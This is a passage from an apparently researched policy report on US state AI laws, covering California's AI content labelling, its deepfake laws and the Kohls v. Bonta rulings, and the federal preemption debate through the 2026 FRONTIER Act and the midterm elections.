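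Some labels are easy to remove. A common kind is metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the picture. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and websites can drop it when they compress an upload. A watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels, can survive a screenshot, but heavy editing or a pass through another AI model can damage it. The Act requires the hidden label to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", a standard that metadata alone would probably not meet, but providers need only do what is technically feasible.

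AB 853 tries to close some of these gaps by covering other companies. From January 1, 2027, social media sites, search engines and other large platforms with over two million monthly users must check what people post for provenance data and show users what they find. A 2026 amendment, AB 2713 (CalMatters, 2026), bars them from knowingly stripping system provenance data where keeping it is feasible. They can ignore data that doesn't follow widely adopted standards. Requirements for cameras and phones start in 2028, according to *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (Senator Josh Becker's office, 2026), so that real photographs can also carry evidence of their origin.

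The platform rules should help a lot with the Fresno image, because the neighbour could see its origin in her feed without having to find the right tool. They will help much less against a determined hoaxer, who can take a screenshot or run a modified model on his own computer. If he got the model under licence, the provider must act once it knows he has disabled the labels, but it has no duty to check for this.

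The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Only the attorney general and local government lawyers can sue. At one violation a day, ignoring the law for a year would cost about $1.8 million. A leading AI company could easily pay that, but it would ruin a hobbyist, and SB 1000 has just extended the law to hobbyists.

### Deepfakes

The deepfake laws have three different targets: election content, sexual images, and copies of performers. The governor's statement summarises them as follows.

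| Target | Law | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | AB 2655 | Makes platforms with at least a million California users remove or label deceptive election content that people report, during set periods around an election |
| | AB 2839 | Bans knowingly distributing election material with deceptive AI content, and extends the ban from 60 days to 120 |
| | AB 2355 | Makes political committees disclose AI-made or substantially AI-altered content in their advertisements |
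| Sexual images | SB 926 | Makes it a crime to create and distribute realistic sexual fakes of an identifiable person that cause serious distress |
| | SB 981 | Makes social media platforms provide a way to report sexual fakes and get them removed |
| | AB 1831, SB 1381 | Extend child pornography law to AI-made material |
| Performers | AB 2602 | Voids some contract clauses that allow digital replicas |
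| | AB 1836 | Bans unauthorised digital replicas of dead personalities in films, recordings and similar works |

SB 926 covers only images that a reasonable person would believe to be authentic, so it may not apply to someone who posts a sexual fake with "AI-generated" written across it, even though the label does little to help the person in the picture.

AB 2602 voids a digital replica clause only if the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of how the company will use the replica *and* the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. It therefore protects a film extra who signs away her scan "for any purpose" without a lawyer or union, but not an actor whose lawyer let the same clause through. Legislators went further in 2026 by passing SB 1111, which clarifies that a person's voice or likeness includes certain computer-generated replicas, according to Wiley's *California Closes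 Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026). Newsom signed updates to the state's likeness laws that September, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

### Kohls v. Bonta

Christopher Kohls challenged the election laws in court on September 17, 2024, the day Newsom signed them. In July, Kohls had posted a parody campaign ad in which an AI-made copy of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy, and Newsom had responded on X that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal". The satire site The Babylon Bee, the video platform Rumble and Musk's X Corp. also brought challenges.

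Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 that October, on free speech grounds, and struck it down at the end of August 2025. The law let people sue users who posted or reposted a prohibited deepfake. It covered content likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral chances, so a flattering fake carried much less legal risk than a hostile one, which is why the challengers called it viewpoint discrimination. Parody was allowed only with a label in text at least as large as any other text in the video, and a label that size would have filled the screen in Kohls's video.

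Mendez ruled against AB 2655 in August 2025 for a different reason, its conflict with Section 230, as Spoto (2025) reported in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally prevents states from holding websites liable as the publisher of what their users post. A state law that punishes a platform for leaving up a user's video does roughly that. A court-approved agreement then barred the state from enforcing AB 2655 against services that Section 230 covers, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative legal group on the challengers' side, published the text of the agreement. Because AB 2655 regulates only platforms, the state can enforce little of it.

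The agreement left the free speech claims against AB 2655 undecided. California has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the challengers' March 2026 brief (Alliance Defending Freedom, 2026) argues both Section 230 and free speech. Even if the state wins on Section 230, it would still face the claim that AB 2655 restricts political speech, and Mendez's view of AB 2839 suggests he would accept that claim. AB 2355, the disclosure rule for political committees, was not part of the case.

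### Why disclosure has done better than bans

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content, and there is no general exception for lies. The state must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Protecting elections is a compelling interest, but judges tend to see rebuttal as a less restrictive remedy, and they are especially wary of letting officials decide which claims about a candidate are deceptive. Courts apply an easier test to laws that require the publication of facts about a product, because these laws add information to public debate without removing any.

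Courts have not blocked every content ban, though. A federal court twice refused xAI's requests to block Minnesota's 2026 law against AI "nudification" (making fake nude images of people), according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). California's laws on sexual images are probably also safer in court than its election laws, because the harm falls on a specific person who did not consent.

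Disclosure requirements can also fail in court. AB 2839's required label for parody did, because it overwhelmed the joke. SB 942's hidden label looks much easier to defend because it doesn't change how the picture looks and records only its origin.

A Ninth Circuit decision from September 2024 is less favourable to AB 2013. The court sided with X Corp. against another California transparency law, which made social media companies report how they defined and moderated hate speech and misinformation. It applied strict scrutiny because it saw those reports as compelled opinions on controversial subjects. California has the better argument for AB 2013, since a list of datasets is much closer to a product label than to an opinion about hate speech. But the same appeals court will decide xAI's case, and so far the state has only one district judge's preliminary view in its favour.

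## Should one federal law override state AI laws?

The case for one federal law is strongest for rules about building the largest AI models, because a handful of companies build them and offer the same model in every state. It is much weaker for rules about how a local employer uses hiring software. It is weakest for a moratorium, which would bar states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years without replacing those laws with federal rules. Republicans in Congress tried a moratorium first, in 2025, and failed badly. Later proposals have been narrower, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

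When Polis signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024, he warned legislators that a patchwork of state rules could hamper innovation, and he wanted Congress to preempt such rules, including the new Colorado law. The House's bipartisan AI task force was more cautious. It wrote in its December report that preemption is flexible, since Congress can set either a floor that states may exceed or a ceiling that they may not. The task force didn't choose between them and recommended studying existing AI rules. Its co-chair Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has since led two attempts at preemption.

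### How federal law can displace state law

The simplest way for Congress to override state AI laws is express preemption, which means passing a statute with a clause that bars states from regulating something. Section 230 contains such a clause, which is why California can enforce little of AB 2655, its law on election deepfakes on large platforms.

Under conflict preemption, a federal law can override a state law even without a clause saying so. This happens if a company cannot obey both laws, or if the state law seriously obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Few state AI laws are at risk at present, because there is little federal AI law for them to conflict with.

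Companies can also challenge state AI laws under the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over interstate trade and which courts read as a limit on the states. A state may not favour its own businesses over outsiders, or impose a burden on interstate trade that clearly outweighs the local benefit. State AI laws generally treat in-state and out-of-state developers the same, so a challenger would usually have to rely on the burden test, which is hard to win. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. An AI company that has to change its model to comply with California law has much the same complaint as those farmers.

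An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, because the Constitution makes federal laws supreme and only Congress can pass them. A president can tell agencies to use powers that Congress has already given them, and an agency's rule can preempt state law, but only within those powers. In 2019 a federal appeals court struck down the Federal Communications Commission's attempt to block all state net neutrality rules, because the agency had no authority for a blanket ban. The law firm Jenner & Block predicted that states would remain the main source of new AI regulation, citing the executive branch's limited power to act alone. EPIC goes further in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase these laws. EPIC is right about presidents acting alone, but its claim about agencies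 is too strong, because Congress could give an agency that power.

### Compliance costs and competition with China

The most common argument for a federal law is that following fifty different state laws is expensive. A company that sells hiring software nationwide has to read each state's law, work out whether it covers the product, and help customers write the required notices. Much of this work costs a firm with ten employees as much as a firm with ten thousand, so it hurts small firms more.

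How much differing state AI laws cost businesses is unclear. The best-known estimate is for privacy laws, not AI laws. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, estimated that fifty different state privacy laws would cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year. It extrapolated from estimates for existing laws and counted lost productivity as well as compliance. This is poor evidence about the AI laws of 2024, most of which concern deepfakes or government agencies and cost an ordinary business little or nothing.

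Supporters of preemption also say that state rules will help China overtake the United States. This is more plausible for rules on training large models than for a rule requiring telemarketers to disclose that they use a chatbot. But the states' rules on large models are fairly light. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. China also regulates AI. Since September 2025 it has required both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content, which is more than California's SB 942 now requires.

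The protection people would lose without state rules depends on what federal law already covers. A job applicant in Chicago would keep her federal protection against disparate impact, but she would lose her right under Illinois law to know that the employer used AI. Victims of sexual deepfakes would still have the federal Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes publishing such images a crime and requires platforms to remove them. No federal law requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, as California's AB 2013 does. Congress could fill these gaps later, but it has tried and failed for years to pass a general privacy law, so a promise to do so would not be reliable.

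### One rule or fifty experiments

A single national rule is easier to follow, but a bad one applies to the whole country. Colorado's experience supports letting states go first. If Congress had enacted the Colorado AI Act in 2024, undoing it would have taken another act of Congress. Instead, one state wrote it, found it unworkable and replaced it, and other states could watch. But Colorado never enforced the Act, so nobody knows whether annual impact assessments would have reduced discrimination.

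The best reply to the case for state experiments is that their effects reach other states. Training a separate model for California is expensive, so developers may apply California's rules everywhere, and people in Ohio would then live under rules made by legislators they can't vote out. This concern is much weaker for an Illinois rule about how Illinois employers treat applicants.

The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, suggests the Clean Air Act as a model because it sets a federal baseline and lets states adopt stronger protections. The Act's distinction between factories and cars makes it an even better precedent. States can set stricter limits for factories within their borders, but the Act generally bars them from setting their own standards for new cars, which manufacturers sell nationwide. California can seek a waiver from that ban, and other states can then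 copy its rules. A large AI model is more like a car, while an employer's use of hiring software is more like a factory.

### Do state laws really conflict?

State AI laws rarely conflict so directly that obeying one means disobeying another, though some differ sharply. Illinois and Texas, for example, have very different rules on disparate impact, but a company can follow the Illinois rule in both states without breaking Texas law.

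Many laws are also similar because legislators copy bills, as they did with Workday's model bill. The clearest recent example is three laws on "frontier" models, the most capable ones: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists some differences. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, so a developer that reports within 72 hours meets all three deadlines.

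This similarity weakens the patchwork argument, but it also weakens the case against preempting these particular laws. If three laws are nearly the same, following all of them takes little more work than following one, and replacing them with a federal copy loses little protection. But states would lose the ability to tighten the rules later, which matters a lot when the technology changes this quickly.

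### The 2025 moratorium and the defence bill

In May 2025 the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending package that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. States could not have enforced laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, except those that make AI easier to deploy. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025), which campaigns for AI safeguards, warned that the House and Senate versions would affect far more than frontier models. The House text would probably have blocked Colorado's Act, AB 2013 and Illinois's employment law, and Congress offered no federal rules to replace them.

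Senators wanted to pass the package with a simple majority, which they can do only for provisions that affect the budget, so they rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then agreed on a five-year version that spared some laws on child safety and on artists' likenesses. Blackburn, whose home state of Tennessee had passed the ELVIS Act, later backed out. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

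The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once the deal had collapsed. But the moratorium had divided Republicans, and 17 Republican governors had written to Congress against it, so its supporters could not blame the defeat on Democrats.

Republican leaders revived preemption that autumn and tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. They dropped it in December without a vote. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes Senate Majority Leader John Thune as calling the measure "controversial" and saying that both sides were "kind of dug in".

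### Trump's executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard—not 50 discordant State ones", as quoted by the pro-business Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026). The order singled out Colorado's Act. It told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some of their remaining federal broadband money. The order also asked the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard that would preempt state ones, and it asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs.

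Most of these instructions depend on powers the agencies may not have. For example, the Federal Trade Commission's statute bans companies from deceiving consumers, and reading it as a ban on state discrimination law is a stretch. Withholding broadband money could put more pressure on poor, rural states, but an agency can attach only the conditions Congress has allowed.

The best-known result so far is the Justice Department's intervention against Colorado in April 2026. Its lawyers, who had no federal AI statute to cite, relied on the Equal Protection Clause rather than preemption. That approach works only against laws that arguably violate the Constitution, so it would do little against a disclosure law like Utah's. EPIC has opposed each federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast. WLF supports a national standard but concluded in June 2026 that preemption would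 need a bipartisan compromise.

In March 2026 the White House published a framework for the federal AI law it wanted Congress to pass. Biometric Update reports that the law would preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and bar states from regulating AI development, which the framework calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States would keep general laws against fraud and harm to children, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI. The line between development and use is sensible, but "undue burdens" is much vaguer, and AI companies would have a strong incentive to argue that any expensive law qualifies.

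### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, used the same line in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft they released on June 4, 2026. The draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

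Unlike the moratorium, the draft included federal rules. Frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and pay for independent audits every six months. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could have helped enforce these rules.

*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, gives the sponsors' list of laws the draft is meant to override, which includes two of the 2024 laws. Whether the draft would override the others depends on its exceptions for general laws and for laws on using, offering or distributing AI.

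| 2024 law | Under the June 2026 draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 (training data) | Displaced | Named by the sponsors |
| California SB 942 (labels) | Partly displaced | Named by the sponsors; voluntary federal standards would replace watermarking duties |
| Illinois HB 3773 (AI in employment) | Kept | Covers employers' use of AI, within a civil rights statute |
| Election and sexual deepfake laws | Kept | Cover making or sharing content, not building models |
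| Tennessee ELVIS Act (voice clones) | Probably kept | Covers use and distribution, including of cloning software |
| Utah SB 149 (telling customers about AI) | Kept | Covers use |
| Colorado SB 24-205, if it had survived | Split | Deployers' duties kept; vendors' duties on training and testing at risk |

The draft would have left most of the 2024 laws alone, but displaced the main one on training data, AB 2013, and weakened the main one on labels. The public would have gotten much less in return for those two laws than for the frontier safety laws. Trahan's office defended displacing AB 2013 by saying that it applies to startups and open-source developers as well as large companies. That is a fair complaint, but exempting small developers would fix it.

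SB 942 shows how hard it is to separate rules on AI development from rules on deployment. A provider has to build the hidden label into its image generator, which sounds like development, but the label appears only when someone uses the generator, which sounds like deployment. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the same difficulty with chatbot laws that require companies to change how they train or test a model before release.

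ARI thought this problem would invalidate far more laws than the sponsors admitted. In *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), it argues that only a developer can fix a biased model, so protections against biased hiring software must reach development. But Illinois can punish an employer for using a biased tool without telling the vendor how to train it, and a vendor whose customers keep getting sued will soon fix its product. ARI's argument about evidence is stronger. Often only the developer's records can show why a model treated people differently, so discrimination will be harder to prove if a state can't require those records.

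A three-year block on state AI laws could be extended. Supporters of preemption often cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred new state taxes on internet access, also for three years at first. Congress kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016. State officials had reason to suspect the same would happen with AI, and Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) describes them as anxious. The White House was another obstacle to the House draft because it was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at governing frontier AI, but said Congress should pass a version with narrower preemption.

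### The narrower bills that followed

The sponsors largely took that advice. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would preempt state rules for developers on only three subjects, namely transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits, and incident reporting. The bill text (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) covers disclosures about training only if they relate to catastrophic risk. AB 2013 deals with matters such as copyright and personal information, so it should survive, as should SB 942. None of the 2024 laws in the table seems likely to be preempted.

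The new clause has its own drawbacks. It is narrower than the June version, but it has no expiry date, so it could last much longer. It also bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" without defining "new". The sponsors say in their summary that the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53 and RAISE, but a state could argue that a law already in force isn't new.

Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, now backs the bill, according to *ICYMI* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI called the bill an improvement but still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

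Senate negotiators were working on their own bill. The September draft would put a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

### After the midterms

Democrats won the November 2026 midterms and will control both chambers of Congress from January, according to Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. They expect the patchwork of state laws to remain, but think the election result could lead to a federal standard. If the current Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act by early January, the bill will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

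The election makes a broad moratorium very unlikely and a federal floor, which would leave stricter state laws in place, more realistic. There is still some bipartisan interest in legislating. On November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline for a broad AI safety bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

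But a floor would not give the White House what it asked for in March, because companies would still have to follow the strictest state's law, and Trump could veto it. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so a ceiling would need the support of Democrats who have spent two years defending state laws. The most likely compromise is a ceiling that covers only frontier safety, like the FRONTIER Act, and leaves states free to regulate deepfakes, hiring and most other uses of AI.
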